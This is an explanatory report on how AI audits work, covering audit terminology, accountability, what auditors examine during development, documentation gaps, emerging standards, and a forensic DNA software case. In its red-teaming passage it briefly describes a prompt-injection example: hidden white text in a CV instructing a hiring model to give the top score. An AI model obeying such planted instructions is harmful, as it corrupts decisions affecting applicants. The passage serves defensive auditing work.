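# Auditing AI development: how audits work, who performs them and whether they change practice

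## What an AI audit is and how it is meant to create accountability

In an AI audit, an independent auditor compares evidence about an AI system, or about the organisation that builds it, with stated criteria and reports a conclusion to someone else. Regulators, companies, academics and journalists all do work called AI auditing, such as checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages women or whether a developer keeps its own safety promises. The practice comes partly from financial auditing and product certification and partly from social-science tests for discrimination. The word "audit" has different meanings in these traditions, and people who call for AI audits often mean quite different exercises.

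### The parts of an audit

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit begins so that the auditor knows which information to collect.

Suppose a software company sells a model that scores job applications, and a bank uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The target of the audit is one version of that model, as the bank uses it. The software company is the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines. The criterion might be the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The evidence is the bank's log of scores and interviews.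 If 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women reached an interview, the rates are 30% and 21%. Their ratio is 0.70, so the model does not meet the criterion. The auditor's conclusion applies only to this version, at this bank, during the months the log covers. It is intended for whoever can act on it, such as the bank's board or a regulator.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) accept laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies as audit criteria, so criteria vary a good deal in how firm they are. The target of an audit has to be more definite. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, left out studies of prototype models that researchers had trained themselves, because they involved no real product. It also counts an assessment as an audit only if accountability is an explicit or implicit aim, a condition that ISO/IEC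 does not have. On that view, a fairness study with no bearing on any decision about a product is research, even if its measurements are careful.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit report state its scope, its reasoning, the level of confidence it supports and the conditions under which it stays valid, because changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. Readers of the public version are the most likely to believe that the audit guarantees more than the auditor had a mandate to check, a problem financial auditors call the expectations gap.

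### Evaluations, red-teaming, impact assessments and certificates

Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that policymakers and practitioners often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably.

A model evaluation measures some property of a model. For example, a researcher might run 10,000 old job applications through a hiring model and report how well its scores predict later job performance. The result becomes audit evidence once somebody compares it with a requirement. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. They pair it with verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true. The audits they propose for AI developers include both.

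Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail. A tester might hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the model to award the top score. If this works, it proves that the weakness exists but gives little idea of how often applicants exploit it. Bogen points out that red-teaming has two aims, which need different designs. To discover harms that nobody foresaw, an organisation needs a broad group of testers who are free to try what they like in realistic conditions. Specialists, perhaps following a fixed protocol, are better for checking whether a known safeguard holds. Such a check comes close to an audit if someone has set the acceptable failure rate beforehand.

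An impact assessment is more open-ended. The bank might consider whether people with gaps in their careers will stop applying, or whether recruiters will stop reading applications with low scores. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that such assessments consider the trade-offs behind a system and can cover much more than a single product feature. They add that the assessed organisation usually conducts the assessment itself.

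IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives the ISO/IEC definition of certification as third-party attestation, meaning that an outside body declares that something has met its requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, adds that the declaration is not in itself a legal guarantee. An audit of the job-scoring model can be good even if the model fails, but a certifier issues a certificate only if it decides that the model passed. A bank that sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the ratio was 0.81 or 0.99.

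### First, second and third parties

Auditors have long classified audits by the auditor's relation to what is being audited. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the provider performs a first-party activity on its own product, either itself or through a consultant whose work it controls. In a second-party activity, the assessor has an interest as a user, as the bank would if it examined the scoring model before renewing the contract. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO's auditing guidelines match first-party audits with internal audits, second-party audits with audits of suppliers, and third-party audits with certification and statutory audits.

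Researchers define "internal" and "external" auditors differently. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract internal, even an outside firm that the company is legally required to hire. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls such a firm external and reserves "third-party" for auditors the audited company has not hired, such as regulators and journalists. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts even a colleague from another team in the same company as a second party. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the terms conflict and advise looking at the actual arrangements for each audit.

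| Source | Another team inside the developer | A firm that the developer hires | A university group without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | First party | Third party if independent, first party if the developer controls it | Third party, unless it has a user interest |
| Raji and colleagues | First party, internal | Often "third party", yet internal because of the contract | External oversight, by convention not an audit |
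| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | Internal | External |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | Internal | External | Third party |
| *Pragmatic auditing* | Second party, internal | Third party | Black-box audit, if it has no inside access |

For accountability, audits are best classified by who may rely on their conclusions. In an internal audit, people independent of the team under review report to the organisation's own board or management. In an external audit, an outside body reaches a conclusion that people beyond the organisation are supposed to be able to trust. One consulting firm can do either kind of work for the same client.

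*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that organisations seldom share internal audit results with outsiders, who tend not to find internal audits credible. Outside auditors who have no contract with the company can choose their own questions, but according to Birhane and colleagues they struggle to get the information they need and risk retaliation from the company.

### Transparency and accountability

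Accountability requires more than transparency, which makes information available to those who need to judge a system or an organisation. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

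Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly because some forums, such as ombudsmen in many countries, obtain redress without any formal power to punish. "Sanction" also suggests only fault-finding, although forums often judge an actor favourably and may even reward it. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. In the job-scoring example, the actor is the software company or the bank, not the model, because the model has no conduct to justify and cannot suffer consequences.

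Disclosing how an algorithm works may not be enough for outsiders to understand it. In the 1970s American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and ranked its own flights first. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), who describe the case in *Auditing Algorithms*, doubt that the same remedy would work for modern platforms. The discussion site Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did.

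Accountability does not require full public disclosure. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety and security details confidential, and that interpreting those details takes expertise anyway. Verma and colleagues use the term "auditability" for the records, logs and access that let an independent person check a system, even if the public cannot inspect how it works.

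The auditor is often only part of the forum. Bovens gives the example of public audit offices, which expose waste and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who has to press the head of the agency. Most AI auditors cannot enforce their recommendations either, so the effect of an audit depends on who receives the findings.

### From evidence to correction

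An audit changes a system only if five steps succeed in order: the auditor gets access to evidence, draws a sound finding from it, and discloses the finding to a person or body with power over the auditee, which then imposes a consequence, and the auditee corrects the fault. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes a similar sequence, from a request for an explanation through judgement and sanction to an update of the AI. It models the sequence as a Markov chain, in which each step leads to the next with a certain probability. If each of the five audit steps had an independent 80% chance of success, only about one audit in three would end in a correction (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

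If a software company refuses to hand over its logs, the auditor may have to test a similar open-source model instead, and the findings may not hold for the company's product. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of Proctorio, an exam-monitoring product, that had to test the open-source software that the product is built on.

Even an auditor with full access can reach a wrong or incomplete finding. An auditor who compares only men with women will miss a gap between ethnic groups. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition products without measuring demographic differences. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

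An audit report may go to a product manager who files it away. Raji and colleagues cite reporting that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Publishing results can also fail to create accountability if the company chooses the message. Clearview AI advertised its face-matching product as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a civil liberties group's test method, but that result had no bearing on the legal disputes over how the company had collected its images.

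There is no consequence if the bank's board reads the ratio of 0.70 and renews the contract because the model saves money. Consequences can also fall on the wrong people. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. And the software company may accept a penalty, adjust the cut-off score only for the type of job the auditor examined, and leave the gap in place for all other jobs.

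The chain can hold without any formal power. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman found what appeared to be hard-coded rules that put Google's own services, such as Google Health, at the top of some searches. Google changed its algorithm after the finding was publicized. Some benefits also don't require all five links. Bovens notes that actors change their conduct in advance when they expect a bad verdict, and Brundage and colleagues hope that developers will invest in safeguards earlier if they expect outside review. This effect requires a believable threat, which depends on the chain having held often enough before.

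### From housing tests to company audits

The first audits in this line were studies of racial discrimination in housing, which economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s, according to Sandvig and colleagues. Such studies send out testers who are alike in every relevant way except one, such as race, and record how landlords treat them. Labour researchers adapted the method to hiring. They sent employers equivalent CVs, randomly assigned the name Emily or Lakisha to each, and counted the replies. Random assignment let them attribute a difference in replies to the name. They kept the statistics simple enough for a judge to follow, and did not ask the employers for consent because a warning would have spoiled the test.

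Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 to turn this method on internet platforms. They described five designs:

- reading the platform's code;
- asking users what they see;
- sending automated queries and collecting the results, known as scraping;
- creating false accounts that behave like users, or "sock puppets";
- paying or recruiting many real people to act as testers.

They thought the last was the most promising, largely because automated queries and false accounts risked breaking platforms' terms of service and the US law against unauthorised computer access. They also saw that the purpose had shifted. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, but an algorithm audit would mean accusing one named company, which would probably fight back.

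Audits of this kind multiplied. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, a period that began with Gender Shades, a well-known test of commercial face-analysis products. But most outside tests take place only after a product's release and cannot show how the developer chose its data or which warnings it dismissed. Researchers therefore turned to auditing development itself. In 2020, Raji, Smart and colleagues published a method for auditing a system inside the company before launch, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed giving third-party auditors privileged, secure access to private information to check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness.

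In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed widening audits again, to cover the whole company. They warn of "abstraction error", which means judging overall risk from one component. A model may pass every test even if thieves could copy it from a poorly guarded server or staff use a more dangerous, unreleased version internally. Their auditors would therefore also examine information security, internal use and how managers make safety decisions. By September, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, could list state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for outside assessment. It cautions that assessors still find it notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they want to know.

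## What auditors examine in the development of an AI system

Auditors with access to a developer's internal records can examine planning papers, code, data-cleaning logs, meeting minutes and incident reports as well as the finished product. *AI auditing tool*, a catalogue that the UK's National Audit Office produced with five other national audit offices, covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control and live operation. The European Data Protection Board (2024) advises auditors to inspect a system as the organisation has implemented it, because a design document may describe something different.

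The job-scoring model from the previous section would pass through all these stages. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), an audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), covers many of them. The auditors looked at 14 models that the tax office had built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024, and judged its arrangements for AI "partly effective". They concentrated on governance and records. ANAO says it is still building the capability for more technical audits.

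### From the choice of problem to the training data

The software company wants its model to find good applicants, but no dataset has a column for "good applicant". The company has to pick a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. It could use managers' ratings after a year in the job, or whether past recruiters invited the person to an interview. With the second choice, the model learns to imitate the recruiters, including any prejudice they had. A model can predict a badly chosen target very accurately. For example, the US health algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues accurately predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs.

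Auditors ask for the project proposal, the alternatives that the team rejected and any legal or ethical assessment. These documents show what the team considered at the time, which people may later remember differently. The NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers often optimise a numerical score and neglect compliance, transparency and fairness. The people who will use the model to make decisions may also fail to tell the developers what they need. At the Australian tax office, staff had largely defined the business problem for each of the 14 models, but risk management and the assessment of ethical, privacy and legal questions had gaps. In August 2024, 74% of the office's AI models in production had no completed data ethics assessment, although its own framework required one.

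The auditor also asks for the risk register, a list of what could go wrong, with a rating for each risk that usually combines likelihood and impact. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample register for a frontier developer. It lists theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, with a rating of 15, and staff misuse of an unreleased model with a rating of 8. The misuse entry has no date for its last assessment, which suggests that nobody has checked its rating, so an auditor could start there.

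The main document about data is the datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, and suitable uses. Data cards, a similar format, focus on where the data came from, how representative it is and what ethical issues it raises, according to *MetaGAI* (2026). To check either document, an auditor would want the raw files, the instructions to labellers and the log of records that the team removed.

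In the hiring example, managers' ratings are the labels, and they exist only for people whom the company hired, so the data contain no evidence of how rejected applicants would have performed. A good datasheet states this limitation, which a test on the same data would miss. Developers do not always document such limitations. ANAO found that tax office staff had assessed two potential biases for their models on work-related expenses but lacked evidence that they had considered whether the data were fit for purpose.

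### Training, testing and release

For the training stage, the auditor needs to establish which code, data and settings produced each version of the model. The change log describes changes in words, and the version-control system stores each code edit with its author and time. Gomez and colleagues suggest searching that history for unauthorised or undocumented edits, which could introduce a security weakness. They also suggest comparing the cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, of the tested and deployed models. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Matching hashes show that the company tested the model file it released, but they do not cover the software around it.

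Test records should include the criteria the team set beforehand, the test data and the raw results, including those from failed or abandoned runs. If a team tried 30 versions against the same test and published the best score, that score probably overstates the model's performance. The model card, a short public summary of a model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations, leaves out most of this detail. A system card is meant to describe the whole product, including filters and other software around the model, but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards focus on the model and omit details such as access controls, security patches and logging.

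Gomez and colleagues advise auditors reviewing red-teaming reports to verify that a fix addresses the underlying weakness as well as the prompts the testers used. If the company responded to the white-text trick by blocking the tester's exact sentence, a differently worded instruction might still work.

The record of a release decision should name the people who approved the release and list the evidence they saw, the objections they heard and any conditions they set. An auditor can compare the decision with the company's stated limits and search the minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Gomez and colleagues suggest also asking for a case in which the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision. If the company cannot name one, its models may not have come near the limits, or its managers may ignore the framework. At the tax office,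 ANAO found no clearly defined arrangements for testing, review and approval across the development process. Staff had planned each deployment but only partly verified and validated the models.

After release, the auditor asks for performance figures, complaints and incident reports. The figures need a baseline, such as the interview rates before the bank introduced the model, to show what the model changed. ANAO found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models as a group. The work-related expenses models had some monitoring, but the reports included no baselines. Companies can also delete incident records before anyone reads them. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a routine deletion schedule erases conversations that investigators need to find the cause of an incident.

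### Checking documents against practice

The company under audit writes most of these documents itself, so auditors ask two things about any control, such as a rule that two people must approve each release. They ask whether it would work if everyone followed it (design effectiveness) and whether people do follow it (operating effectiveness). Auditors can often judge design effectiveness from documents, but to judge operating effectiveness they need evidence of what people actually did.

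| Document | What the auditor compares it with | A discrepancy that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Raw files, labelling instructions, cleaning logs | The team removed records that the datasheet still counts |
| Model card or system card | A re-run of the tests, fingerprints of the model files | The published score belongs to an earlier version |
| Risk register | Incident reports, minutes | A risk has caused two incidents but its rating has not moved |
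| Change log | Version-control history, deployment logs | An edit reached the product without an entry in the log |
| Release record | Launch time, test dates, interviews | Managers signed the approval after the launch |

An auditor who starts from the change log can confirm that each listed change took place, but will not find changes that nobody listed. To find those, the auditor has to start from the code history and compare it with the log.

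Auditors who re-run a company's test should use the same model file, data and settings. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a slightly different score on one re-run proves little, and auditors may need to repeat the test many times. Even an exact match shows only that the company reported its result correctly, and the test may still have measured the wrong thing.

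Interviews help explain gaps in the records. An engineer may mention an undocumented shortcut or say that a deadline cut testing short. But people forget, and some have reasons to protect themselves. An auditor would therefore speak separately to the person who ran a test and the person who relied on it, then look for a log entry or message that supports one account.

Auditors cannot always see all this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous capabilities. Gomez and colleagues report that METR read documents about the method but did not test the model. It could therefore judge whether the method was adequate, but could not confirm the results. Under internal-audit standards, an auditor with such restricted evidence should offer only "limited assurance" and explain why.

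### A model that passes its tests

Suppose an auditor reviews the job-scoring model before any bank uses it. According to the model card, the model recommended 30% of men and 26% of women for interview in a test on past applications. The ratio is 0.87, which meets the four-fifths rule. The auditor re-runs the test and gets the same figures. The tested file has the same fingerprint as the file the company plans to release.

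The datasheet, however, lists 12,000 applications, and the test covered only 10,200. According to the cleaning log, a script had dropped every application with a gap of more than a year in the work history, because the gap left a date field empty, which crashed the test software. The script removed applications from 300 men and 1,500 women. An engineer says in an interview that the team meant this as a temporary fix. The finished product keeps these applications, since a bank cannot throw them away, and treats the empty field as zero years of experience.

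The auditor puts the 1,800 missing applications through the product, which recommends 10% of the men and 10% of the women.

| Applications | Men recommended | Women recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the company's test | 1,710 of 5,700 (30%) | 1,170 of 4,500 (26%) | 0.87 |
| Removed by the script | 30 of 300 (10%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) | 1.00 |
| All | 1,740 of 6,000 (29%) | 1,320 of 6,000 (22%) | 0.76 |

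The model meets the criterion in each part of the data but fails it overall, because women submitted five of every six removed applications. A better test would also have exposed the fault, but the auditor needed the cleaning log to know which test to run. The release record shows that the managers who approved the model had seen only the figure of 0.87, and that nobody asked about the missing applications. The company has to correct how the product reads dates and repeat the test on all 12,000 applications. It should also require future test reports to include the number of records the team excluded and the reasons.

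### Three levels of review

The auditor in this example worked at three levels. The re-run test concerned the model, the handling of empty date fields concerned the surrounding technical system, and the approval concerned the organisation's governance. Gomez and colleagues compare reviews at these levels for frontier AI developers. A model-level review might check whether tests for dangerous capabilities accurately reflect what the model can do. A system-level review covers access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level review examines who may approve or stop a release and whether warnings reach the board.

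| Level of review | How fast findings go out of date | Cost to the organisation | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High: new attacks and model designs overtake them | High: needs scarce specialists and repeated tests | High: can hold up a release directly |
| Technical system | Medium: logging and access controls change more slowly | Medium: ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of it | Medium: touches key infrastructure but usually not the release process |
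| Governance | Low: decision structures seldom change | Low: mostly interviews and documents | Low: adds procedures and reports |
| All three together | Low: one level can reveal or make up for a failure at another | High: needs several kinds of expert | Medium: the company can schedule the parts to limit disruption |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has measured them. They would probably differ for a small hiring model, which an ordinary statistician could test in a few days. Some are also debatable. Gomez and colleagues point out that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025 and that such growth can change a company's risks long before the next scheduled audit. Governance findings at a fast-growing developer may therefore go out of date sooner than the table implies. In a combined review, findings about the model still go out of date as quickly as they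 would in a review of the model alone. Model-level review may cost less than it appears to, because many frontier developers already pay for outside tests before release and have the necessary equipment and procedures.

A company that chose what to audit by cost and delay alone would review only its governance, and could miss weak security. Before its data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known software weaknesses unpatched and attackers used them. Model tests also miss weak security. A review of the monitoring system can establish whether staff would notice an attempt to get round the model's safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

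### How complete developers' documentation is

Most of the recent evidence concerns published documents. A company may hold fuller records internally, but the audit of the Australian tax office suggests that an auditor should not assume that it does. Verma and colleagues report that people in the industry tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because developers often work on several projects at once.

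Developers document their training data especially badly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average was about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high test score comes from memorization. The average was 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the index has since changed its criteria, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

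The pattern is similar on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated lists of components for about 98,000 models. Licence information appeared in 73% of the lists and dataset information in 39%. The software that generated the lists may have caused some of the gaps.

Even where a model card exists, it may be hard to use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 model cards from the same site. Information about usage appeared under 97 of those names. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 20% addressed how to interpret its outputs or inner workings. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) likewise found that developers stress capability and reliability and overlook explainability, user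 autonomy and fairness, though it covered only ten actual cards. Research papers have the same weakness. *AGENT-O* (2026), a proposal for documenting healthcare AI agents, scored 279 papers and found that 83% reported governance and safety incompletely, while 26% reported evaluation incompletely.

Developers publish plenty of test scores, but usually without the details needed to repeat the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside body had both reported the same test, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the outside bodies had filled in 16.6%. The data come from a community repository, so a setting that a developer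 published elsewhere could count as missing. The settings matter because when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

Change logs are incomplete, at least for safety frameworks, the documents in which frontier developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions and compared the changes with the developers' own accounts. Developers failed to identify 64% of material changes on a strict standard, which required the account to make clear both what had changed and in which direction. On a lenient standard, which counted only changes that the account did not touch on at all, the figure was 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers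 left these out more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52% on the strict standard). The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results.

Anthropic has published a marked-up text with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. The marked-up text for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes. A reader with only the version history and change log would have missed two of them on the strict standard. An auditor should therefore keep dated copies of such documents and compare the versions directly.

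## The standards an audit measures against

The job-scoring model failed its audit because its ratio of 0.76 was below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Without that rule, the company could have described 0.76 as either good or bad. A criterion also has to specify which cases count. The same model reached 0.87 in the company's own test, so it would have passed if the rule had let the company choose the applications.

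### Where criteria come from

Auditors take their criteria from the law, from published standards, from the auditee's promises or from their own judgement, and the source determines what they can conclude.

| Source of criteria | Example for the job-scoring model | What the auditor can conclude if the evidence is good |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A ban on discrimination in hiring | The evidence is consistent with the law, or points to a breach |
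| Technical standard | A published method for testing selection rates | The model met the stated requirements under the stated conditions |
| Management standard | Rules for how a company assesses risks and approves releases | The company follows the required procedures |
| The auditee's commitments | A promise to test every version for gender gaps before release | The company kept its promise, or broke it |
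| The auditor's own criteria | A limit on how many points a career gap may cost an applicant | The model meets, or misses, a standard that the auditor has to defend |

Laws carry the most weight because a court or regulator can punish a breach, but legislators often word them loosely. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The auditor has to interpret such words, and a court may later disagree. Even the four-fifths rule does not settle whether an employer has broken US discrimination law, since a gap within the rule's limit can still be unlawful and an employer can sometimes justify a larger one.

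An auditor who measures a company against its own commitments can judge whether the company kept them, but not whether they were adequate. A company that promised only to "consider" testing for gender gaps could hardly break that promise. Companies can also rewrite their commitments, and Zhu found that frontier developers do this with their safety frameworks.

When no existing rule covers a fault, as with many newly discovered ones, auditors have to set their own criteria, which the auditee can dismiss as arbitrary. Auditors can answer that complaint better if they write the criteria down before seeing the results, because anyone who picks the threshold afterwards can choose it to get the verdict they want.

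### NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups its advice under four functions: govern (assign responsibilities and set policies), map (describe the system's context and risks), measure (test and monitor) and manage (decide what to do about each risk). Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so an auditor can report which recommended practices a company follows but has no pass mark to apply. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an October 2026 article from a US group that promotes AI legislation, describes the framework as voluntary and being updated. State lawmakers are using the framework as a baseline for binding rules. California has asked a state agency to convene working groups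 on standards for outside verifiers.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation directs its AI work. Unlike NIST's framework, it contains requirements that a certifier can check. The organisation sets its own objectives for AI, selects controls to address its risks and must justify omitting any control the standard lists.

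The European standards for the AI Act have a legal effect that the other two documents lack. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

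Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, had clearly reached this stage by late 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*) and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. It links the standard above all to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a guide from the British standards body BSI, points companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 to a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system, so they do not have to start again.

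Other parts of the set are unfinished. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists both that draft and the first part of a framework for AI trustworthiness as under development. The delay has affected the law. When the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cited the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Act will now take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

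CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary measure to make up time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they can skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation has a positive outcome, in which case they leave the comments from that consultation for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that the faster procedure also moved some drafts to a smaller group, and that several members of the drafting committee warned it could undermine consensus. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

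### A managed process and a working system

A company can earn a certificate for its management system and still sell a model that fails. Suppose the software company's procedure requires a gender test before each release, a manager's signature and a plan to correct any failure. A certifier checks 20 past releases and finds a test report and a signature for each. The certifier can fairly conclude that the company follows its procedure. But if the script that dropped 1,800 applications ran before all 20 tests, every report contains the same error despite the signatures.

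To show that the model works, an auditor needs a performance criterion, cases that resemble real use, and results. The conclusion covers only the version tested, so evidence about the process is still useful. It gives some indication of how the company will treat versions it has not yet built.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286* ties quality to legal compliance more closely than a general management standard does. In the draft, "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, including accuracy. But a quality management standard does not specify how accurate a hiring model has to be. While the companion standards remain drafts, auditors have to find many of their tests and thresholds elsewhere.

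### The DNA software that met the standard

Vague requirements can weaken an audit even when it includes performance tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case in US forensic laboratories.

Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software measures how strongly such a mixture points to a suspect by calculating a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed with how probable they are if an unknown person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times as probable if the suspect contributed. The analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the result considerably. According to its makers, STRmix, one of the two leading programs, was in use at 91 US laboratories by March 2025 and had been used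 in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

A laboratory has to run its own tests on the software before using it in criminal cases. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits. They analysed five public reports on STRmix, totalling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's laboratory and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They extracted every requirement that contained the word "shall" and gave ambiguous wording its most permissive reading. On that reading, they found that all five audits could count as compliant. They then compared the reports with the purposes set out in the standard and its factsheet.

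The main purpose of validation is to find the limits beyond which a laboratory should not rely on the software, such as a maximum number of contributors or a minimum amount of DNA. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded genotyping results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated. Yet none of the five reports ruled out any type of sample because of the errors it recorded.

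ASB 018 refers to "limitations" but neither defines the word nor requires anyone to list them, so the laboratories could comply without doing so. The factsheet explains the word, but nobody checks compliance against the factsheet. The definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but no requirement obliges a laboratory to write any. The laboratories therefore had no clear point at which the software failed. Maryland recorded false positives at rates as high as 1.3% and false negatives as high as 16%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had never said what rates it would accept. New York's earlier report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

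Other requirements were just as easy to satisfy:

| What ASB 018 requires | The least that counts on a permissive reading | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Address precision, the variation between repeated runs | Any discussion of it in the report | Maryland used a single four-person sample, New York's later audit eight samples |
| Evaluate the inputs that users choose | Any experiment that changes one input | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors when they measured its error rates |
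| Include samples that represent the laboratory's casework | A statement that the software suits its intended use | No laboratory specified the range of samples it planned to analyse |
| Perform "sufficient" studies of variability | Two samples that capture one source of variation | No report explained why its sample sizes were large enough |
| The laboratory "shall validate" the system | Some part in conducting or reviewing the study | The software's developer submitted the summary and data files for Colorado's audit |

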